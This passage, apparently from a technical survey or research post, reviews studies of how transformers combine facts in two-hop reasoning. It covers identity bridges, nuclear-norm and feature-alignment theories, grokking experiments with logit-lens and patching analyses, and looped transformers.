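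The data in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* consist of N separate chains with one pair of relations, such as "husband" and "birthplace". The model learns to answer "Bob" to the prompt "Alice, husband" and "Porto" to the prompt "Bob, birthplace". The identity bridge is the prompt "Bob", with no relation, and the answer "Bob". Training includes no two-hop questions such as the test prompt, "Alice, husband, birthplace".

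Leaving out the relations for now, a single chain gives this table:

| | Bob | Porto |
|---|---|---|
| **Given Alice** | 1 | x |
| **Given Bob** | y | 1 |

The two facts require the two ones. The direct link from Alice to Porto is x, and the link from Bob to himself is y. As long as xy is no greater than 1, the nuclear norm of the table is

√(4 + (x − y)²).

Without an identity bridge, y can take any value, and the norm is smallest, at 2, whenever x and y are equal and lie between −1 and 1. A model with no link from Alice to Porto (x = y = 0) has the same norm as one with a strong link (x = y = 1), so the implicit bias of gradient descent gives no reason to expect the link. An identity bridge sets y to 1, and then only x = 1 gives the smallest norm.

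This is the same table that produced the reversed link from Bob to Alice, but with different labels. For reversal, the three known entries came from one fact and two identity bridges, while here they come from two facts and one identity bridge. As with reversal, a single merged matrix would not benefit.

### How the relations choose the kind of answer

A link from Alice to Porto is not enough, because Alice also has a link to Bob, and it may be stronger. The model needs the relations to decide between people and places. The scores below show how this works. They are adapted from an example in the proof, satisfy every training requirement with a margin of at least 1, and come close to the smallest nuclear norm when there are many chains. (They leave out small constants that don't affect the ranking.)

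| Prompt | Bob | Porto | Other husbands | Other birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| husband | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| birthplace | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice, husband | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bob, birthplace | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice, husband, birthplace | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The model stores the first four rows, and the last three are sums of those. The last row is for a prompt the model has never seen, and in it Porto scores 1 higher than Bob and 0.5 higher than every other birthplace.

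The link from Alice to Porto, x, is 0.5 here rather than 1 because the identity bridge contains no relation. Bob's row must put Bob at least 1 above Porto without help from a relation, and in this example Bob's link to himself, y, is 2. The two-by-two table then has its smallest norm at x = 0.5, which is still enough to lift Porto above the other birthplaces.

The identity bridge also ensures that Porto outscores Bob. The model must score Bob at least 1 above Porto when given "Bob" alone, but Porto at least 1 above Bob when given "Bob, birthplace". The word "birthplace" must therefore shift the scores by at least 2 in favor of places. In the least-norm solution, Bob leads Porto by exactly 1 after "Alice, husband", so adding "birthplace" puts Porto ahead by at least 1. By Theorem 1, with identity bridges and a large enough N, the right answer to every two-hop question outscores all the others.

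According to Theorem 2, the model fails on every two-hop question if the training data contain no identity bridges. The proof shows that the least-norm solution gives the relations no weight, because Alice only leads to Bob and Bob only leads to Porto, so the model can fit the data perfectly without them. Even if the relations kept some weight, the two hops are symmetric in the data, so "husband" would favor people exactly as much as "birthplace" favors places, and the two would cancel in a question that contains both. In either case, only Alice's row determines the answer, which is Bob, by a margin of at least 1 over Porto. The model of Zhu and colleagues gives the same wrong answer because it has no way to use the relation, whereas this model could use it but can fit the training data without doing so.

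In the full problem, some of the ties in the two-by-two table also disappear. In the symmetric solutions covered by the proof, the link from Alice to Porto is between −1 and just below 0, so Porto scores lower than the other birthplaces.

Both theorems rely on an assumption that rules out least-norm solutions of a different form. Like the theorems on reversal, they describe the global minimum, which training may not reach.

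The simple calculation does not fully explain longer chains. For a three-hop question, the two-by-two table becomes a three-by-three table, with identity bridges for both intermediate entities, and the nuclear norm is smallest when every entry is 1. That includes the direct link from the first entity to the last, so the model should succeed. But *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* reports that the one-layer model failed on three-hop questions after training on single facts and identity bridges, and succeeded when the training data also included two-hop examples. Something the calculation leaves out, probably the relations, must matter.

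### Aligning Alice with Bob

Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a model with trainable attention. They follow the weights through a finite number of training steps, instead of describing where endless training would end up. In their model, a value matrix comes after the attention and turns each token's embedding into an internal vector. A *feature layer* then turns the result into scores for the possible answers.

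Training has two stages. In the first, the attention and the value matrix change while the feature layer keeps its random starting weights. These weights give each possible answer its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A training step on "Alice, husband" moves Alice's internal vector towards the direction for the answer "Bob". A step on the identity bridge, which in this model has its own relation token, moves Bob's internal vector towards the same direction. By the end of the stage, the two vectors are almost parallel. Proposition 4 states that their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, approaches 1.

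In the second stage, only the feature layer changes. It learns to output "Porto" when it receives Bob's vector together with "birthplace". Alice's vector points in nearly the same direction, so the model outputs "Porto" for her too. Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that at some point in this stage, the training loss is close to zero and the model makes no mistakes on the two-hop test.

Without identity bridges, Alice's vector moves towards the direction for "Bob" and Bob's moves towards the direction for "Porto". The cosine similarity between the two vectors stays close to 0 (Proposition 5), and the model is right one time in N, the same as guessing at random among the N possible answers (Theorem 5). In experiments with a one-layer model, the similarity was 0.91 and the success rate was 100% with identity bridges, compared with 0.006 and 1.7% without them.

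Even with identity bridges, the fact about Porto pulls Bob's vector away from Alice's. To offset this, the theorem assumes that the training data repeats the first-hop facts and the identity bridges κ times for each second-hop fact, where κ has to grow slowly with the number of chains. As a rough estimate, if every sentence pulled equally hard and the directions were exactly at right angles, the similarity between the two vectors would be κ/√(κ² + 1), which is 0.71 for κ = 1, 0.95 for κ = 3 and 0.98 for κ = 5. On a closely related one-layer task, Xu and colleagues measured 0.67, 0.92 and 0.94. The model answered every test question correctly in all three cases, so the repetition seems to be more important for the proof than for the model's accuracy.

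The proof also needs very large embeddings, whose dimension must grow faster than the cube of the number of chains if the feature layer's width and scale are fixed. Large embeddings, small starting weights and a small learning rate limit how much the attention changes. The theorem therefore shows that trainable attention need not disrupt the mechanism, but it doesn't show that attention contributes to it.

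Xu and colleagues conclude that identity bridges are necessary in their setting, and they are also necessary in the model that adds up rows, because nothing else connects Bob's name as an input with his name as an answer. But neither theory covers transformers that use the same embeddings for reading and predicting tokens, such as GPT-2.

### Can the identity bridges come last?

If alignment has to happen before the model can transfer Bob's birthplace to Alice, the order of training should matter. Xu and colleagues prove that it does for reasoning by analogy. Suppose people rest on both chairs and sofas, and a sofa is furniture. The model should conclude that a chair is furniture too. It does so if it learns the use of both objects first and the sofa's category afterward (Theorem 2). It does no better than guessing if it learns the sofa's use last, after the chair's use and the sofa's category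 (Theorem 3). The model fits all the training facts in both cases.

Two-hop questions fit this pattern if Alice replaces the chair and Bob replaces the sofa. Both lead to the answer "Bob", Alice through her marriage and Bob through the identity bridge, and this is the property they share. Bob's birthplace corresponds to the sofa's category. The theorems then suggest that identity bridges work if the model learns them before the birthplaces, but not if they are added after it has learned both hops. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues prove the order effect only for analogies.

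The failure in Theorem 3 is partly built into the setup. Alignment takes place in the value matrix, but that matrix is frozen during the second phase of training and only the feature layer changes, so facts introduced in this phase can't produce any alignment. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which all the weights of a one-layer model, now with a nonlinear feature layer, could change throughout training. The model's success rate was 100% when the sofa's category came last, but 0.67% when the sofa's use came last. The similarity between the two objects still reached 0.44 in the second case, compared with 0.71 in the first, so some alignment had occurred without producing the right answers.

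### Why the solution is a shortcut

Xu and colleagues test the model with a prompt that contains the subject and the second relation but not the first, so it is not quite a two-hop question. In the family example, the prompt is "Alice, birthplace". Taken literally, it asks where Alice was born, but the theorem counts Bob's birthplace, "Porto", as correct. So the theorem shows that the model attributes Bob's birthplace to his wife. This kind of inference is reasonable for chairs and sofas but usually wrong for married couples.

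The missing relation may also explain why the two theories predict different failures without identity bridges. The prompt "Alice, birthplace" still favours places as answers, so the model may guess a place at random. If the prompt also contains "husband", the two relations cancel and the model answers "Bob".

The model that adds up rows reads the full question, but it would make the same mistake about Alice. Adding the rows for "Alice" and "birthplace" in the table of scores gives 1.5 for Porto, 1 for the other birthplaces and 0 for Bob. The word "husband" lowers the score of every birthplace by the same 0.25, so it doesn't affect the choice between Porto and Lisbon. The model has a direct link from Alice to Porto and never uses Bob's row when it answers. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* therefore calls the solution a shortcut and distinguishes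 it from step-by-step reasoning.

Theorists already knew that transformers generally need at least two layers of attention for multi-hop reasoning, but Huang and colleagues point out that a one-layer model can sometimes get around this requirement with a shortcut. A model that actually takes two steps still needs at least two layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on data that included two-hop examples. It formed a representation of the bridge entity in its lower layers before it carried out the second hop.

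The shortcut works in the theorems because Alice has no birthplace of her own in the data. Suppose instead that Alice was born in Lisbon and her husband in Porto, while Diana was born in Porto and her husband in Lisbon. Changing the prompt from "Alice, birthplace" to "Alice, husband, birthplace" must then shift the scores from Lisbon towards Porto. For Diana, adding "husband" must shift them the other way. But a model that adds up rows gets the same contribution from "husband" for both women, so it can't answer all four questions correctly with any choice of weights, with or without identity bridges.

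A second first-hop relation causes the same problem. If Alice has a boss as well as a husband, her row needs links to both men's birthplaces, and the words "boss" and "husband" can't pick out the right one for each woman individually. The two theorems about the row-adding model cover only the case with one relation per hop, which avoids this problem. In the paper's experiments, the one-layer model becomes less accurate as the number of first-hop relations rises from one to nine.

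## Do deeper transformers combine facts under the same conditions?

A network with many layers could look up Alice's husband in one layer and his birthplace in a later one. It wouldn't need the shortcut that the one-layer models depend on, so the one-layer theorems could be wrong about it in two ways. It might answer two-hop questions without any identity bridges, or it might use the bridges to work in two steps and handle several relations at once. In practice, deeper transformers behave much like the one-layer models when each hop has only one relation, but less so as the facts become more varied.

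### Failure without identity bridges

Zhu and colleagues adapted their 24-layer reversal experiment to chains of three names, A, B and C. For 140 chains, the training data contained both single facts and the conclusion, "A ⇝ C". For another 60, it contained only the single facts, and the network was tested on the conclusion. None of the 540 training sentences was an identity bridge.

Over ten random seeds, the network learned its training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing conclusions. When Zhu and colleagues gave it one name from a test chain and recorded the logits, the links from A to B and from B to C were strong, but the link from A to C was close to zero. The failure persisted with 12 and 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, and with names of two or three tokens.

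This is a fairer test than the theorem in one respect, because the one-layer model's output doesn't depend on the relation, so that model could not have learned the 140 example conclusions. The 24-layer network learned them, so it could distinguish ⇝ from →. It seems to have memorized each conclusion as a separate fact, though 140 examples may be too few to learn a general rule from. The network also trained with strong weight decay, which should favor a small nuclear norm. It still formed no link from A to C, which fits the theory that such a link needs an identity bridge.

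Zhu and colleagues found one exception. They gave every name two tokens, a letter for its place in the chain and a number for the chain itself, so one chain might be A7, B7 and C7. The network then completed prompts such as "A7 ⇝" correctly for chains whose conclusions were not in its training data. It could do this without chaining facts, by writing "C" and copying the 7.

### GPT-2 with and without identity bridges

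Xu and colleagues ran the same experiments on their one-layer model and on a 12-layer GPT-2, with 100 chains each. They trained all of GPT-2's weights together, whereas in their proof the model's parts are trained one after the other. The table also includes the order effect, which they tested on the chairs and sofas of the analogy task. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the internal vectors for Alice and Bob, or for the chair and the sofa. In GPT-2, they measured it on the last internal vector before the output scores.

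| Task and training | One layer: similarity | One layer: success | GPT-2: similarity | GPT-2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, with identity bridges | 0.91 | 100% | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| Two-hop, without identity bridges | 0.006 | 1.7% | 0.016 | 0% |
| Analogy, sofa's category last | 0.97 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Analogy, sofa's use last | 0.001 | 0% | 0.43 | 0.7% |

On the two-hop task, the two models match in outcome and alignment. GPT-2 reached a training loss of about 0.1 with and without the bridges, so incomplete training doesn't explain the failure.

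The test question was again "Alice, birthplace", without the word "husband". GPT-2's score of 99.7% therefore means it almost always gave Alice her husband's birthplace. A deep network will use the shortcut when the data allow it, even though it has enough layers to do something else. Because the question leaves out the first relation, it can't show whether GPT-2 could have chained the two facts.

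Alignment also came more easily in the deeper network. When every fact appeared equally often in training, the similarity between the chair and the sofa was 0.98 in GPT-2 and 0.67 in the one-layer model. Xu and colleagues separately trained GPT-2 on unrelated inputs and found that those with the same correct answer became more alike from layer to layer.

The GPT-2 experiment used unusually small starting weights (a standard deviation of 0.003 instead of the usual 0.02), which may have helped, but the result doesn't seem to depend on them. The model that adds up rows comes from *Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025), later retitled *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. In that paper, GPT-2 with ordinary starting weights also performed well with identity bridges when there was one relation per hop, and failed without the bridges.

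Their GPT-2 still needed the identity bridges, even though it used the same embeddings to read and predict tokens, which might have been expected to replace them.

### The order of training

The last two rows of the table show that the order matters in GPT-2 too. It always inferred that a chair is furniture when it learned the sofa's category last, but almost never did when it learned the sofa's use last.

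In the second case, the similarity was close to zero in the one-layer model with the frozen value matrix. It was 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in the one-layer model whose weights could all change throughout, so GPT-2 behaves more like a one-layer model with ordinary training than like the one in the proof. In both GPT-2 and the ordinarily trained one-layer model, late training on the sofa's use produced some alignment but hardly any correct answers.

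Forgetting may explain part of the result, along with alignment. In the failing order, the model learns categories first and then what things are used for, so it may have partly forgotten the categories by the time it is tested. In the successful order, it learns the categories last. Forgetting would therefore lower the test score in the failing order, which the theory also predicts.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned three pretrained models on everyday sentences written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, such as "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture". The models had to name the other object's category. Their success rates were as follows.

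| Model | All facts together | Category last | Use last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Learning the use last was the worst order for all three models, as the theory predicts. But the theorem predicts a score no better than guessing, and these models were right between a third and half of the time. Pretraining probably explains the difference. The theorem assumes that the chair and the sofa start with unrelated embeddings, but a pretrained model was trained on text about both and may represent them alike before fine-tuning. It may also have learned already that a chair is furniture. Without a score from before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of the 53% or the 33% came from the analogy.

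The alignment measurements are less convincing here than in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5, the three kinds of training ranked the same by similarity as by accuracy. But Llama was more accurate with the category last than with all facts together, although its similarity was slightly lower (0.80 against 0.82). In the worst order, Llama also answered more questions correctly than Qwen-2.5 despite its lower similarity (0.64 against 0.75). In Qwen-3-8B, the similarity of the full internal vectors barely differed between the three orders. Similarity matched the ranking by accuracy only after Xu and colleagues restricted the comparison to the strongest 20% of feed-forward activations at the relation words. They suggest that the full vectors contain much that is irrelevant to the task. This is plausible, but the restricted measure is weaker evidence because they chose it after the first one failed.

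These fine-tuning experiments also concern only analogies. They don't test whether identity bridges would help a pretrained model with two-hop questions.

### Giving Alice a boss as well as a husband

If Alice has a boss as well as a husband, a one-layer model can't choose between its direct links to the two men's birthplaces. Lin and colleagues tested whether deeper networks have the same limit by varying what they call the *complexity* of the data, C, the number of possible two-hop answers for each subject. C equaled the number of first-hop relations because every experiment used only one second-hop relation. The training data contained single facts and identity bridges but no two-hop examples.

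The facts were arranged so that each relation shifts the answer by one place. For person 5, the first relation leads to city 5, the second to city 6 and the third to city 7, and the same pattern holds for everyone else. Across all the people, each relation leads to nearly every city, so the word "boss" alone doesn't favor any particular city. With C relations, a model that adds up rows can link person 5 to the C correct cities, but it has to guess which one matches the relation in the question. It would be right 1/C of the time, which is 100% for one relation, 50% for two and 11% for nine.

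As C rose from 1 to 9, the accuracy of the one-layer model and standard GPT-2 fell together. Transformers in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma showed the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. This is stronger evidence than the shared failure without identity bridges. Almost any network does worse on harder data, but a deep network could in principle have used its extra layers to tell the husband from the boss. Its accuracy instead followed that of the one-layer model, which can't tell them apart.

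GPT-2's logits also matched those of the one-layer model, in which each subject has a direct link to its two-hop answer. Lin and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps by *patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another input to see how the answer changes. If a network first identifies Alice's husband as Bob, then replacing its representation of Bob with one of Carl should change the answer to Carl's birthplace. If it has only a direct link from Alice to Porto, it has no such representation to replace. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard transformers also tend to use a shortcut instead of reasoning step by step.

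### Smaller starting weights and stronger weight decay

The one-layer theory attributes the shortcut to a preference for weights with a small nuclear norm. If that is right, strengthening the preference should help. Lin and colleagues tried two ways of doing so: stronger weight decay and smaller initial weights. The initial weights had a standard deviation of d^−γ, where d is the number of inputs to a weight matrix and γ is greater than 0.5. For a matrix with 768 inputs and γ = 1, the standard deviation would be 0.0013, about a fifteenth of the usual 0.02.

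Small starting weights matter because the strength of a link depends on a product of weights. If both factors are tiny, each has a tiny gradient, and the link grows slowly at first. As a result, the model learns patterns that many training examples share sooner than patterns that belong to a single example.

Both changes made GPT-2 much more accurate on the complex data. With small starting weights, its accuracy still fell as C rose, but more slowly. Its accuracy was also higher than 1/C, so it must have used the first relation to choose among a subject's possible answers.

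The row-adding model can't explain this improvement. Its shortcut works by giving Alice and Bob similar links, and Xu and colleagues also describe an internal vector for Alice that points the same way as Bob's. But Alice's vector can't match several people's vectors if those point in different directions. If the vectors for her husband and her boss are at right angles, hers can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.71 with both. For nine people whose vectors are all at right angles to each other, the maximum is 0.33.

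A deeper network can avoid the compromise by aligning the *combination* "Alice, husband" with Bob and "Alice, boss" with her boss. Lin and colleagues found signs of this. They compared the internal vectors after "Alice, husband" with those after "Bob", layer by layer, using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a flat map. With strong weight decay or small starting weights, the two sets of points moved closer together, but in standard GPT-2 they did not. In a network with small starting weights and C = 2, the alignment began to appear before the network could answer two-hop questions, and accuracy then rose as the alignment increased.

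The maps are only suggestive, because t-SNE distorts distances and they show six examples per setting. Still, to look up the second fact, a network would need an internal vector that represents Alice's husband as Bob. The nuclear-norm theory correctly predicted that a stronger preference for shared structure would help, but the mechanism that seems to result is impossible in a model that adds up rows.

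### Fine-tuned language models

Lin and colleagues also looked for the direct link from subject to answer in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts from TwoHopFact, a dataset of two-hop questions about the real world, and filtered the data by bridge entity so that the test questions would be out-of-distribution. Then they sorted the questions into those a model answered correctly both before and after fine-tuning, those it answered correctly only afterward, and those it still got wrong.

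To measure the direct link, they left out the first relation, as Xu and colleagues did. A question about where a novel's author was born became a prompt saying that the novel "was born in the city of". After fine-tuning, the models gave the author's birthplace a higher probability in response to this prompt. The increase was larger when the models answered the full question correctly, and slight when they still got it wrong. Lin and colleagues report the same association on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions.

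The shortcut theory predicts this, but a model that reasons in two steps could produce it too. Novels don't have birthplaces, so a capable model might take the prompt to be about the author, identify the author internally and then recall the birthplace. Better recall of either fact would raise the probability of the right city for both prompts. Novels and their authors' home cities also appear together in real text, which may have created direct links before fine-tuning. A better test would remove the direct link and leave the two single facts intact.

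The fine-tuning data contained no identity bridges, so Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies a substitute. They gave saved versions of OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, one worked example and asked them to repeat the name of a bridge entity. Accuracy was consistently high, but a model can repeat a name by copying it from the prompt, as induction heads do. Accurate copying doesn't show that pretraining has the same effect as an identity bridge, which trains the model to connect "Bob" as an input with "Bob" as an answer in a way that also affects what it predicts about Alice.

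### A task on which identity bridges did not help

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network on single facts and identity bridges, without any two-hop examples, as Lin and colleagues had done. The network learned its training data almost perfectly but scored zero on every kind of two-hop question. The same network could answer unseen two-hop questions when its training included two-hop examples, so it had the capacity to do the task.

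Their data were far more varied, with 200 entities and 20 relations. Every entity was the subject of one fact for each relation, so a two-hop question about Alice could start in 20 ways and continue in 20 ways from each resulting entity.

| | Data with falling accuracy | Data with zero accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First-hop relations | 1 to 9 | 20 |
| Second-hop relations | 1 | 20 |
| Two-hop questions per subject | 1 to 9 | 400 |
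| Can the same entity be a subject, a bridge and an answer? | No | Yes |
| Does the subject have its own fact for the second relation? | No | Yes |

Venuto and Venuto consider the failure consistent with the decline Lin and colleagues reported. They call their experiment a conceptual adaptation, not an exact reproduction, because the data differ in several ways.

The number of relations alone probably doesn't explain a score of zero. For a question that ends in "birthplace", Alice has 20 possible bridge entities and so at most 20 possible answers. A model that linked Alice directly to all of these answers, but could only guess among them, would still be right at least 5% of the time. It seems that either the shortcut didn't form or the model favored some other answer.

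The last two rows of the table suggest why. In the one-layer theory, "birthplace" lifts Porto above Bob by favoring places over people. When any entity can be the answer to any question, the second relation has no separate class of answers to favor. In these data, Alice also has her own birthplace, say Lisbon. Training on that fact requires the network to answer "Alice, birthplace" with Lisbon, while the shortcut would make it answer with Bob's birthplace. In the data behind the theorems, no training sentence conflicts with the shortcut in this way.

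Weight decay may also have contributed. Venuto and Venuto set it to 0.03, and Lin and colleagues found that stronger weight decay helped on complex data. Nobody has yet combined their remedies with data in which every entity can play every role.

Two simpler experiments would separate the possible causes. The first would keep a single relation per hop, where identity bridges work well, and add a birthplace for each subject. If a deep network's accuracy on the full question, "Alice, husband, birthplace", collapsed, the conflict with Alice's own birthplace would be enough to make the shortcut fail. The second would use 20 first-hop relations but keep subjects, bridges and answers separate. The one-layer account predicts about 5% accuracy in this case, so a score well above that would mean the deeper network had learned to use the first relation.

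## How do deeper transformers learn to combine facts from examples?

The identity-bridge experiments tested whether a network could combine facts without training on any answered two-hop questions. Ordinary text answers some of these questions, so a more realistic training set includes examples. Zhu and colleagues gave their 24-layer network 140 examples, but it learned nothing it could apply to other chains. With hundreds of thousands of examples and very long training, however, an eight-layer network does learn to combine facts it has never seen together, and it does so in two steps.

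### Generalization long after memorization

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the experiment that most later studies copy. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 facts, for 40,000 atomic facts in total. The network saw all of these in training. A random 95%, the *in-distribution* facts, were also used in two-hop examples, such as "Alice, husband, birthplace" with the answer "Porto". The other 5%, the *out-of-distribution* facts, appeared only on their own. The main run had 7.2 two-hop examples per in-distribution fact, or about 274,000. Every entity had its own token, and the network learned to predict only the answer.

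After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training examples right but had scored no higher than 9.2% on new two-hop questions built from in-distribution facts. When Wang and colleagues kept training, accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps as the network had needed to fit its training data. Such a long delay between memorizing and generalizing is called *grokking*, which other researchers first saw on small algorithmic tasks. Accuracy was still zero after two million steps on questions whose component facts were both out-of-distribution.

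The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to atomic facts. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio made no difference. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. The effect of the ratio helps explain why the 24-layer network failed, because in separate chains two facts yield only one conclusion, so the ratio can't exceed 0.5. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of data with an eight-layer network, put the minimum ratio for grokking at about 5.4. The 24-layer network was also tested only on chains whose facts had appeared on their own, and even a grokked network scores zero on those.

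### Two lookups in one pass

Wang and colleagues used two methods to see how the network produced its answers. The *logit lens* treats an internal vector as if it had come from the last layer and reads off which token it would make most likely. *Causal tracing* is a form of patching, which means swapping internal vectors between inputs.

The trained network splits the task at layer 5. At the position of the word "husband", the lower layers look up Alice's husband and produce a vector that the logit lens decodes as "Bob", while the position of "birthplace" retains the relation. The upper layers then combine Bob with the relation to produce "Porto".

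Most of this change happens during the long delay. At the start of the delay, the logit lens could already decode "Bob" from a vector inside the network, but replacing that vector rarely changed the answer. The network had probably memorized "Alice, husband, birthplace" as a separate fact by then. The second lookup later formed slowly in the upper layers.

Wang and colleagues use the number of facts each method has to store to explain why a network would replace a method that already fits its training data. Memorizing everything requires storing 40,000 atomic facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers. The two-step method stores at most 80,000 facts, because it needs only the atomic facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those that serve as second hops. Weight decay and the implicit bias of gradient descent both favor the method that stores fewer facts. As this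 account predicts, stronger weight decay shortened the delay before the network switched methods. The argument resembles the nuclear-norm theory of one-layer models, but the number of facts is only a rough measure of the size of the weights, and nobody has proved a theorem from it.

The same account predicts the failure on out-of-distribution facts. If Bob's birthplace was never the second hop in a training example, copying it into the upper layers would not have reduced the training loss, so the network can't retrieve it there when answering a two-hop question. A result from a different task supports this account. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example by age. The network can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. On this task, it did generalize to out-of-distribution facts.

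### Only the second hop has to be in distribution

A question that uses two out-of-distribution facts can't show which of them causes the trouble. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, therefore tested all four combinations, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the test. Both found the same pattern:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
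|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | Rises to about 100% after a long delay |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Rises later |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Stays near zero |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Stays near zero |

In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used some of the in-distribution facts as the second hop. The network could still use these facts as first hops, but it failed every test question that needed them as second hops. It also learned questions earlier when their second fact had appeared more often as a second hop.

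The first hop transfers because a transformer processes text from left to right, so the vector it computes after "Alice, husband" is the same whether the text stops there or continues with "birthplace". Training on the single fact therefore shapes the vector that the model will use to answer the two-hop question. For the second hop to work, this vector also has to resemble the vectors that the model computes for other descriptions of Bob, such as "Carl, brother".

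Ye and colleagues measured that resemblance by cosine similarity. The vectors that in-distribution facts produced for the same bridge entity became more similar as accuracy on the first row of the table rose. The vectors from out-of-distribution facts became similar to them later, as accuracy on the second row rose. This second step happened when in-distribution facts made up 80% of the total, but not at 50% or 30%.

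This is feature alignment of the kind Xu and colleagues describe, except that here the *combination* "Alice, husband" comes to resemble Bob, so what the network learned about Bob's boss can also apply to that combination. Alignment alone is not enough, because the network must also learn to use the aligned vectors. When Ye and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same data, the vectors became similar early, but accuracy on in-distribution questions rose only gradually afterward.

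A network may not be using the bridge entity even when the logit lens can read it. The lens found the right entity in 92% of cases while the network was still only memorizing. To test for use, Ye and colleagues moved the vector for Bob from Alice's question into a question about someone else, for example one ending in "employer". If the answer became Bob's employer, the network had used the vector as "Bob" in the new question. These transplants almost never worked during memorization but did later, mostly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation.

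Training on single facts helped but wasn't essential, since a network trained only on two-hop examples also learned to answer new ones, though more slowly. When Ye and colleagues left out some single facts but kept two-hop examples that depended on them, the network could supply the missing facts.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

To explain why the second hop doesn't transfer, Zhang and colleagues first checked that the lower layers were working correctly. In a two-hop training example, they replaced the layer-5 vector for Bob with one taken from a different single fact about him. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network still answered "Porto", at first only when the replacement came from an in-distribution fact, and then also when it came from an out-of-distribution one. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the network did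 depend on that vector.

Training on the single fact "Bob, birthplace" does not teach the upper layers to look it up, no matter how many times the fact appears in training. The lower layers do the whole lookup, and by layer 5 the vector at "birthplace" already represents Porto, so the upper layers only have to turn this vector into an output. In a two-hop question, Bob and "birthplace" reach the upper layers at separate positions, so the upper layers have to do the lookup.

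Two measurements support this explanation. For single facts, one fixed matrix could convert the layer-5 vector at the relation into the final-layer vector almost perfectly, as expected if the upper layers only pass the answer through. The fit was clearly worse for two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention in three layers at a time. The network still recalled most single facts when layers 6 to 8 could not attend from "birthplace" to Bob's name, but blocking the same layers from attending to "husband" in a two-hop question cut accuracy almost to zero. The second measurement is better evidence, because a good linear fit describes what the layers compute but not what they depend on.

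The most direct test was to give the upper layers the training they had lacked. After the original 3.5 million training steps, Zhang and colleagues fed layers 6 to 8 the internal vectors for an entity and a relation, as a two-hop question would present them, with the answer as the target. This extra training used the out-of-distribution facts one at a time, so it included no new two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on both of the splits that had failed, after fewer than 8,000 additional steps.

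### Using the same layers twice

A *looped transformer* passes its data through the same layers more than once. If the second hop fails because the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, looping should help because both hops use the same weights. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2024 by giving the last four of their eight layers the same weights as the first four. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose above zero, though much more slowly than in-distribution accuracy.

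Zhang and colleagues used the same design with two types of transformer and two sets of facts. Their network had scored close to zero in the two right-hand columns when it used separate weights.

| Looped network and data | Both facts in-distribution | Only first fact out | Only second fact out | Both facts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
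| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports about 80% for the first network with only the first fact left out and 60% with both left out, so the exact figures are uncertain. The Wikidata facts are real, but they come from an unusually dense part of the database, centered on 100 well-connected people. Zhang and colleagues chose it to reach a ratio of 7.2 two-hop examples per fact, compared with about 0.5 in one common set of real two-hop questions.

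Sharing weights helps only if the vector for Bob in the middle of the network resembles the vector for Bob's name at the start. In the looped network, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.81 after the first layer of each pass, compared with about zero at the same layers of the ordinary network. The loop thus pushes the network to represent Bob the same way as an answer and as an input, which an identity bridge also trains it to do.

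Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same effect without shared weights by training the upper and lower halves separately on all the single facts. Accuracy was high when only the second fact was out-of-distribution, but just 15% when both facts were. The number of layers also mattered. A network that used two layers twice reached only about 10% when both facts were out-of-distribution, while looped networks with 16 and 24 layers in total did better than the one with eight.

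Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that looped networks could also answer questions with more hops than any in their training if they ran more passes at test time. Too many passes made the predictions worse, which limited how many hops the networks could handle.

### Does grokking show that a network reasons in two steps?

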